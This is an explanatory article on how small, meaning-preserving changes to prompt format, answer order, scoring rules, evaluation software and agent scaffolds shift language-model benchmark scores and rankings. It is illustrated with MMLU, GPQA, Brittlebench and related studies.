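# Brittle evaluations of large language models under small input changes

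## What is a brittle evaluation, and how does a small change enter a score?

A large language model is a program that, given some text, computes which words are likely to follow. Researchers measure the abilities of such a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually one number, such as 64% correct, which appears in papers, product announcements and public rankings. An evaluation is brittle when the questions and the model stay the same but a small change in the test moves that number a lot. The change might be adding "Question:" before each question, listing the answers in another order, or running the test with different software. The label "Brittle Evaluations" comes from *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023), which lists it among sixteen open problems in the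 field.

### From one question to a score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. One of its questions on US foreign policy asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, option A, is that the crisis damaged support for the American model of political economy. The other options are anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis, more support for American leadership under President Obama, and less use of the dollar. To test a model, someone has to turn the question into a string of text and then turn the model's output into a mark, and there is more than one reasonable way to do nearly every part of this.

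The evaluator puts each benchmark question into a prompt template, which fixes the wording and layout around it. The template may or may not open with a line naming the subject. The answer options may be labeled "A." or "(A)", with or without the heading "Choices:". Edits like these are meaning-preserving changes, because they don't alter the correct answer or the information needed to find it. For models trained for conversation, the expected format often also includes a system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) and special markers. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from an evaluation team at the company Hugging Face, warns that some models perform terribly when the evaluator ignores their expected format.

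The evaluator also chooses whether to put a few solved questions before the real one (few-shot testing) or none (zero-shot testing). Evaluators usually give MMLU with five solved questions. They must also choose the order of the five, and packages can differ on that too.

Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An evaluator can get an answer from those probabilities in two ways.

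Log-likelihood scoring takes as the model's answer whichever listed option has the highest probability. If an option $c$ consists of the tokens $c_1, \dots, c_m$, its score is

$$\log P(c \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(c_t \mid \text{prompt}, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower. Some evaluators correct for this by dividing by $m$, and others don't. Evaluators also have to decide whether $c$ is only the letter "A" or the letter followed by the full answer.

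Generated-answer scoring lets the model write its answer token by token, then applies a rule to extract and check the answer. The evaluator sets the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is picked; at 0 the software always picks the most probable one. The evaluator also writes the extraction rule. If the rule requires a last line of the form "Answer: A", a model that ends with "so it must be the first option" gets no credit, even if A is correct. For answers that no simple pattern can check, many evaluators use an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct or good. Open Evals points out that most models that developers offer only over the internet do not return probabilities, so evaluators can only score their generated answers.

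The two methods can give the same model different scores on the same prompt. Suppose the most probable next token is "Zygote" (an example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*), but the correct letter is the most probable of the four answer letters. The model gets full marks if it is scored by log-likelihood over the letters and zero if it is scored on its generated answer.

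Last comes the averaging. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, treats a score as the mean of the marks on $N$ questions. With the evaluator's choices written out, that is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R\big(f(T(x_i), \varepsilon_i),\, x_i\big),$$

where $T$ puts question $x_i$ into the template along with any examples, $f$ is the model, $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever chance enters its output, and $R$ is the scoring rule that returns 1 or 0.

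In the formula, the same $T$ applies to every question, so even an edit as small as a colon shifts the probabilities on all of them. The answer can flip where two options are almost equally likely, but it stays the same where the model strongly favours one. Suppose that on 1,000 questions an edit turns 60 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong. The score rises by 4 percentage points, although 80 answers have changed. If 40 answers had flipped in each direction, the score would have stayed the same and shown no sign of the 80 changes.

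### What Kaddour and colleagues claimed

Exams depend on the assumption that a person who can solve a problem can also solve a close variant of it. Kaddour and colleagues hold that this assumption fails for language models, which may solve a benchmark problem and then fail a slightly modified version. They call this an uneven capabilities surface. A test therefore has to cover a wide variety of inputs before anyone can conclude much from it. They name HELM, a Stanford suite that standardizes tests across many tasks, as one attempt at a remedy. They also claim that slight changes to the prompt or the evaluation protocol can give "drastically different results".

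An earlier section of the same survey, "Prompt Brittleness", mostly concerns people using models rather than evaluating them. Someone who wants a good summary can try five wordings and keep the best, and the survey lists techniques for doing this well. But an evaluator who reports only the best of five results inflates the score, and if one model gets five tries and another gets one, the comparison is invalid.

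Kaddour and colleagues also write in their survey that larger models and instruction-tuned ones (those with further training on requests paired with good responses) are likely to be more sensitive to small variations in the prompt. They cite Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which does not really support this. Jain and colleagues altered text from Wikipedia in five ways and measured how much each model's output changed. Three of the alterations changed the meaning by inserting "not" into factual sentences, swapping two words at random, or replacing the preceding sentences with unrelated ones. A model that follows the text *should* react to such changes, so they counted a bigger reaction as better, and larger models did generally react more. In another test they appended profanity to see whether the model would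 produce profanity in response. Only one alteration preserved the text, by splitting it every five characters before tokenizing so that the model received the same characters as an unusual series of tokens. On that test sensitivity fell as training compute rose, and instruction tuning had no reliable effect.

Later work suggests the opposite of the survey's claim. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models the same multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. Within a model family, larger models were less sensitive to these changes. Almost all the instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models, and adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity considerably.

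They measure sensitivity by masking the words of a question in every combination, calculating how much each group of words contributes to the model's log-odds of giving the right answer, and recording how much those contributions change with the template. A model can therefore count as sensitive even if it gives the same answer every time. Still, models that do well on this measure also tend to give the same answer across templates, and Qin and colleagues found the same pattern when they paraphrased instructions instead of reformatting them. They tested no closed commercial models, so extending the trend to the largest systems is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

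### Three MMLU scores for one model

The survey's main example of a changed protocol comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face traced the gap to the evaluation package, the software that formats the questions, runs the model and computes the score. The company then ran eight models through three implementations of MMLU.

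| Implementation | Template | What earns the mark | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (UC Berkeley) | Subject line, then the bare question | The right letter is the most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM (Stanford) | Subject line, then "Question:" | The model writes the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI, January 2023) | No subject line; "Question:" and "Choices:" | The right letter with its full answer text is the most probable of the four | 48.8% | 52.7% |

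LLaMA-65B loses 15 points in the last row, and Falcon-40B moves from third place among the eight models to first. The HELM and harness orderings are still similar overall. Their Spearman rank correlation, which measures on a scale from -1 to 1 how closely two orderings of the same models agree, is 0.90. The top model can therefore change even when the rank correlation is high.

The cause of the gap is less clear than the survey's brief account suggests. The original implementation compares probabilities and HELM reads the text the model writes, yet their scores differ by at most 2.4 points on any of the eight models. The harness differs from both in its template and in scoring the full answer text, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The scoring rule probably accounts for most of the gap, since five worked examples had already shown the model the layout. The harness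 did not always give lower scores. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weak model, scored 33.3% under the harness but 25.6% under HELM, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Open Evals note that models learn to handle lettered options only after extensive training, which may be why the weaker ones did better when the full answer text counted.

Contributors to the harness soon rewrote its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face set about rerunning the leaderboard.

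### The same choices in current packages

That repair fixed one test in one package. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared how four packages present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. All four packages use the same questions with the same four answer options.

| Package | Instruction around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
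| lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and ends by suggesting step-by-step thinking | None | 0.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line of the form "Answer: A" | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Puts the question first, then asks for a final letter | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Asks for a last line of the form "Answer: A" | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

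The table gives the harness's settings for models accessed over the internet; the harness has other templates for other cases. Epoch AI's own GPQA runs use different settings. It uses the Inspect package, asks for step-by-step reasoning without worked examples, leaves the system message empty and keeps the provider's default temperature.

When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Epoch AI also found that most developers' self-reported GPQA scores agree closely with its own, which would be surprising if templates changed scores by 15 points. These results are reassuring for modern reasoning models on a simple test, but with 198 questions the standard error of a score near 77% is about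 3 points, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of 2 or 3 points.

Tests of agents leave evaluators many more choices. An agent needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when to stop. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for agents to fix, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

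### Input, scoring rule and chance

When two reports give different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the difference may come from $T$, $R$ or $\varepsilon$, but readers often attribute all of it to "prompt sensitivity".

A change to $T$ gives the model different text, so if its answers change, the model can fairly be called sensitive. A change to $R$ can alter the score without any change in the model's behaviour. For example, an evaluator can take a file of finished answers, loosen the extraction rule, and raise the score without running the model again. LLaMA-65B's missing 15 points are hard to interpret because the packages differed in both $T$ and $R$.

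A score can also change by chance. Temperatures above 0 introduce randomness by design, but setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server, can change that order. Once Thinking Machines made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

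Wording a birthplace differently doesn't lower the score on a multiple-choice test. With agents, early differences grow because each step builds on the last. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Someone who changed the prompt between two of those runs could easily have credited the prompt with a 5-point gain.

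Wang calls this prediction noise, the variation among a model's answers to one fixed question, and separates it from data noise, which comes from having drawn these particular questions and not others equally good. The two add up:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}.$$

Wang also allows that prompt formatting and answer extraction can contribute to prediction noise. Treating them as noise works if the evaluator draws a new template for every run, but evaluators usually fix one template and repeat it. Averaging a hundred such runs removes nearly all the random variation but does not change the template's effect. To see that effect, the evaluator has to ask the same questions in several forms. The evaluator can then calculate the prompt share of variance, which is the fraction of all variation in correctness that comes from changing the form of a question.

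## How far do format, wording and answer order move scores and rankings?

### Layout alone

Each extra form of a question requires another benchmark run, and in 2023 the standard practice was to report only one format. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared formats that differed only in layout. One format might use "Passage:" and another "PASSAGE:". Others changed the separator after the field name, the spacing between fields, or the numbering of the options, such as "(A)", "[A]" or Roman numerals.

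One study tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, drawing ten formats at random for each task and keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. For each task it measured the spread, which is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested in 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

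The 76-point spread is an extreme case, and the median spread is a better guide to what an evaluator should expect on a single task. Even the median depends on how many formats were tested, because adding formats can widen a spread but not narrow it. A leaderboard score that averages dozens of tasks should move less than the score on one task, since the same format can raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others.

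The best format for one model was often not the best for another, which matters more for comparing models than the size of the spread in scores. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B across pairs of formats. When one model led by at least 2 points in the first format, the other led by at least 2 points in the second 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so two careful teams could have published opposite conclusions.

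Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks Are Targets* that small changes to MMLU, such as reordering the options or changing how the answer is selected, moved models by up to eight leaderboard positions.

These models are all old now, and later results from Qin and colleagues on 50 open models suggest that larger and instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to layout. The 2023 figures therefore probably overstate how much changing a separator affects a current model's score.

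### The order of the answers

A model may change its answer to a multiple-choice question when the evaluator shuffles the options, even though the question is the same. This may be because the model favors a position, such as the first option, or a label, such as the letter A. An evaluator can tell these apart by removing the letters, or by reassigning them while keeping the answer texts in place.

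In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested how answer order affects 20 models on three benchmarks. They traced most of the effect to the answer labels, because the models gave some letters more probability than others regardless of the options' content.

Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and picks A on all the others. It scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, 100% if they are all moved to A, and 60% if they are all moved to D, even though its knowledge is the same in all three tests.

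Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled which answer text appeared under each letter. Every model they tested lost accuracy, some more than others. They suggested that leaderboards also consider how many questions each model gets right by chance. In the example above, an evaluator who credited only questions answered correctly in every order would score the model at 60%, the share of questions it knows.

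Meta's Brittlebench, the broadest recent test of small input changes, does not test answer order, so it provides no evidence on whether newer models still have these preferences.

### Typos, spacing and paraphrases in newer models

Brittlebench first appeared in March 2026, and Meta revised it in October. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 changes to existing benchmarks, in four groups:

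- Word-level changes add typos, delete common words such as "the", split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Additions give the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

The tests covered two commercial models and six open ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. The models wrote their answers, and a filter extracted the letter. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on the unchanged questions, then the points lost under the most harmful change in each group.

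| Model | Unchanged | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
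| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, and some of the changes are severe. By default, the software gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make. Typos were the most harmful word-level change for GPT-5, and runs of extra spaces were the most harmful for Claude Opus 4.5. Typos lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points, and spaces around punctuation lowered it by only 0.2.

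Romanou and colleagues had an LLM judge check whether 2,400 altered questions still had the same meaning as the originals. It found five that had lost information needed for the answer, for example where the software had broken up "greater than". Three human experts labeled a smaller sample and mostly agreed with the judge.

Padding can also lower scores, which is stranger because a human reader would hardly notice it. Adding five quotation marks at each end lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%, or from 76.7% to 49.4% when the prompt included worked examples. The two commercial models' scores barely changed, though padding with spaces or line breaks raised Claude's by 1 to 1.5 points.

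A larger model helps only somewhat. Qwen3-32B's score fell less than Qwen3-4B's under word-level changes, padding and paraphrases, and about as much under additions, but typos still lowered its score by 7.5 points.

GPT-5's row shows results with minimal reasoning, and its scores would probably be higher with normal reasoning. In the detailed results, ten quite different edits, including a persona, split words and all three paraphrases, each lowered its score by 3.6 to 5.7 points, while padding barely lowered it. This looks more like one shift common to those runs than ten separate weaknesses, but that can't be checked with only one run per condition.

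Writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to typos, deleted words and extra spaces. These changes lowered its score by 2.4 points on average when it reasoned step by step and by 2.8 when it did not. This comparison leaves out questions where the software could not extract an answer, which may be one reason both losses are smaller than those in the table.

Outside multiple choice, the effects were larger and harder to interpret. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors from the input into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs no longer ran. The logic was often still right, which suggests that the drop reflects a failure to repair the input more than poor programming ability.

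On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while additions raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both starting scores are low for models of this size, so the test setup may have been lowering them before anyone changed a question.

### Does rewording expose memorization?

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.2 points or less. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a much bigger effect on MMLU, where changing the questions' surface form lowered six models' scores by an average of 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper attributes much of this drop to memorization. It counts 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, meaning that they had leaked into training data, and a model that has memorized a question's wording may fail when the wording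 changes.

If memorization of leaked questions were the main cause of the 7-point fall, the paraphrases in Brittlebench should have lowered scores too, since MMLU is one of its benchmarks. But GPT-4o wrote those paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's standardized prose may be easier for other models to read, which could offset some of the loss from changing memorized wording. Word-level changes also lowered scores by 6 to 9 points in Brittlebench, and noise in the text could explain that without any memorization. So a 7-point fall is compatible with leaked questions but is weak evidence for them on its own.

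### How often do rankings change?

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change, and the order differed in 63% of cases. A change that lowered every model's score by the same amount, such as 8 points, would not alter the ranking.

This count includes the smallest possible difference, two adjacent models swapping places. With six models, one such swap gives a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94. In zero-shot tests, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, or about one or two swaps, and 0.63 for padding with line breaks, roughly what results when one model falls three places. Worked examples in the prompt made the rankings more stable, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.97, but even the mildest changes altered the order on about half of the benchmarks.

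Small formatting changes can also reverse the ranking of commercial and open models. On the unchanged questions, Qwen3-32B leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 81.5% to 78.6%. When five spaces are added to each end of the text, Claude leads by 80.1% to 76.1%.

### Splitting the variance

An average can hide answers that flip in opposite directions, so Romanou and colleagues also looked at individual questions. Write 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_i$ be the fraction of forms in which the model gets question $i$ right. The variance of all the marks then splits into two parts:

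$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{within questions}}.$$

The first part is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large when it gets the same question right in one form and wrong in another. The prompt share of variance is the second part divided by the total.

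Suppose four questions are each asked in four forms and receive the marks 1111, 1111, 1100 and 0000. Ten of the sixteen marks are 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the third question's marks change between forms. Their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average variance within a question is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The prompt share of the total variance is 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%.

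In Brittlebench the prompt share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A model that averages 75% and has a prompt share of one half is as inconsistent as one that answers three-eighths of the questions correctly in exactly half of their forms and never changes its answer on the rest. This inconsistency is hard to see from a drop of a few points in the average score.

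One weakness of the share is that it depends on how hard the test is. If the model in the example also answers the fourth question correctly every time, so that its marks become 1111, the within-question part stays at 0.0625 but the total falls to 0.109. The prompt share rises to 57%, although the model has become better and no more sensitive. Romanou and colleagues find that the share exceeds half on MMLU and GPQA, which they attribute to saturation, since many models now do similarly well on those benchmarks.

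They also ran each question only once in each form. If a model would have answered the same prompt differently on a second try, that chance variation counts as sensitivity to the prompt. The reported shares are therefore upper bounds, and estimating how far below them the true values lie would require repeated runs.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, repeats its questions. It has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model gets four tries at each prompt and earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

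Of the 18 models, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure with 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Much of that fall comes from requiring all 16 answers in a family to be right. A model with a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The leading models did far better than that, so their errors cluster on particular prompts or families.

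The strict score doesn't measure sensitivity to wording either, because three of the four prompts in a family are variants that may change the objects or layout of an image as well as the words. A model that counts four mugs correctly and then miscounts seven has failed a different question. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and that Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

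Kelly and colleagues also selected the questions, keeping a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a human. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about easy questions in general. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models' single-try scores. The exam does show that the best current models can score near 97% on a single try and still be unreliable on a sizable minority of simple tasks.

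### How large is this next to the differences between models?

A 3-point loss matters when two models are 2 points apart but hardly matters when they are 30 apart. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effect of changing the prompt with the gaps between models. They had 15 models summarize 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts: a generic one, their usual one with a role and some context, and a detailed one that asked for four sections. The score combined two measures of similarity to a reference summary with an LLM judge's assessment of factual correctness.

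The median model's score differed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst models were 0.242 apart, so the prompt effect was about 14% of that gap. This is a modest effect given that the prompts differed in content as well as form, since the detailed one described what the reference summaries looked like.

The rankings still changed, with some models moving by as many as seven places. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models keep their order, averaged 0.68 between prompts, so about one pair in six switched. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, where a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 is enough to pass several other models. The strong and weak groups stayed apart under all three prompts. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading such rankings as broad tiers.

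Their 14% and Brittlebench's 63% don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. The 14% measures the size of the effect relative to the whole range across models, while the 63% includes any change in ranking, however small the gap between the models.

The 14% also depends on which models are compared. The 15 in MÖVE range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so their scores are bound to spread widely. In Brittlebench, for example, the eight models span 38 points, and the worst word-level change lowers scores by 17% to 25% of that span. Without Llama 3.1 8B, by far the weakest model, the span shrinks to 17 points, and the same kind of change lowers scores by 38% to 55% of it.

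## How much of the variation comes from the test and not the model?

When a score drops after the prompt template changes, the model may have given worse answers, or the scoring rule may have missed good ones. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from the scoring.

### One benchmark, two ways of scoring

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. GPT-4o produced the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts, so they differ in how they word the instruction, label the options and ask for the answer. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers compared log-likelihood scoring with scoring by an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's written response, and marked the response right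 or wrong.

Log-likelihood scoring and the judge differed most on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For the four open models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between templates averaged 0.30 under log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge. Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. Its standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge.

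An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing, but Gemma-2 got about 90% right when it wrote its answers out, so it evidently had the knowledge to answer the questions. Some templates probably made it likely to answer in a different form from the strings whose probabilities the software compared.

However, this comparison changes more than the grading. Under log-likelihood scoring the model doesn't write an answer, so no correct response can be marked wrong by a rigid extraction rule. The ARC-Challenge result shows that a model's written answers can be far steadier than the probabilities it gives to fixed strings, but it doesn't measure how often extraction errors occur in written answers.

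MATH, a set of competition problems, is a cleaner test because both methods grade written answers. The rule simplifies each expression and checks whether it equals the correct one. Rankings were equally stable under the rule and the judge, with a mean rank correlation of 0.96 for both. A good rule can therefore produce rankings as stable as a judge's, at least where answers are in a form software can check.

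### Steady averages, changing answers

The judge helped less on GPQA, where the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. In a ranking of four models, swapping one adjacent pair gives a correlation of 0.8 and swapping both the top pair and the bottom pair gives 0.6, so at 0.50 the order still changes a lot between templates. GPQA is hard for models this small, and their scores are probably close together, so a few questions could change the order. With all seven models the correlation is 0.90, presumably because the three commercial models score higher than the open ones under every template.

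Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA.

On about a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA, at least one template changed whether the model was right, though such changes can cancel out in the average. Hua and colleagues take the consistent results on the other questions as evidence that templates have very little effect on correctness.

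The human grades also allow a rough comparison with Brittlebench. Hua and colleagues measure agreement across templates with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when each question gets the same mark under every template and about 0 when the marks agree no more than chance would predict. For right-or-wrong marks under $n$ templates, kappa converts directly into the prompt share of variance:

$$\text{prompt share} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\kappa).$$

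With twelve templates, this share is between 19% and 30% on the six benchmarks, and is highest on GPQA. Brittlebench found a share of about half for most open models. Part of the difference must come from Brittlebench's harsher changes, and part may come from its answer filter, if it marked some correct answers wrong. The two studies mostly agree on ordinary paraphrases, since these barely lowered most models' scores in Brittlebench.

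So Hua and colleagues are largely right about average scores, but their own data show that single answers remain sensitive to the template.

### The judge has a prompt too

An LLM judge's verdicts may also depend on how its own prompt is worded. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results, but that tests the choice of judge, not the wording of its prompt.

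Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether rewording a judge model's prompt changes its judgments. They took existing judge prompts, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, and asked people to check that the versions described the same task. They then ran five judge models at a temperature close to 0. Repeated runs with an identical prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.89. When the wording changed, average kappa fell to between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on what the judge was rating. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

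Subasic and colleagues also used a single judge model to rank four models under five wordings of the judge's prompt. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, the judge graded correctness from 1 to 5. Kendall's tau between wordings averaged 0.18, which means two or three of the six pairs of models typically changed order. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to fourth. With the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the ranking never changed on one set of dialogues, and tau averaged 0.80 on another.

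The MT-Bench prompt was among the least consistent on individual scores, with a kappa of 0.28, while the correctness prompts averaged 0.47. A prompt can have inconsistent scores but consistent rankings, because a wording that makes the judge one point stricter with every model changes nearly all the scores but not the ranking. SQuAD v2 is easy for strong models, so the four models may have been almost tied on it. A few changed scores could then reorder them, especially since each ranking used only 100 examples.

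Hua and colleagues used their judge for a simpler task, checking whether a response matched a known answer. A judge is probably better than log-likelihood scoring for that task. But when the judge has to give a grade, its prompt is another setting that can change the result.

### Three packages, three measurements

The 2023 comparison of MMLU scores showed that evaluation packages can measure different things under one benchmark's name, and they still do. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three packages with the same nominal settings (zero-shot, temperature 0 and 300 questions). TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias.

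| Package | What it scores on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Likelihood of each full answer | 46.0% | Not run |
| HELM | Likelihood of a text that joins question and answer | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect | Likelihood of each answer letter | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The packages' TruthfulQA scores are 21.7 points apart. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but the standard error of a difference between two such samples is only about 4 points, so sampling can't explain the gap. Inspect gives a higher score than HELM on TruthfulQA and a much lower one on BBQ, so neither package scores consistently higher. The packages also format the conversation differently, and Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of formatting from that of scoring without rewriting the tests inside the packages.

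In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They used one piece of software and varied the template, the temperature, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, which gave 48 configurations for each benchmark. One benchmark was XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. All six possible rankings of the three models appeared, one of them only at a temperature of 0.7.

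An evaluator who wanted a particular winner could therefore have found a defensible configuration that produced it. But finding all six orders doesn't show how common each one is. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues also calculated the share of configurations that went against the majority result (50% would be an even split). The highest share for any pair was 29% on XSTest and 48% on TruthfulQA.

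On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations with log-likelihood scoring ranked the models in the same order, while the 36 with generated answers produced four different orders. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues found that log-likelihood scoring was the unstable method, so neither method is more stable in general.

The three models were small and had been compressed to run on consumer hardware. Li and colleagues repeated four configurations (two templates with two scoring methods) on larger models from two of the families. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst configuration shrank from 35 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 7 for the 32B version, and from 14 to 2 for the Yi models. On TruthfulQA, it grew from 49 to 63 points for Qwen and from 22 to 28 for Yi. This is only a small check, but it suggests that some of the instability in small models disappears with scale, while the gap between two scoring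 methods can remain because the methods measure different things.

### One agent, two scores

An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software around the model. In ARC-AGI-3, agents play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this test with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results from ARC Prize, the test's organizer, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

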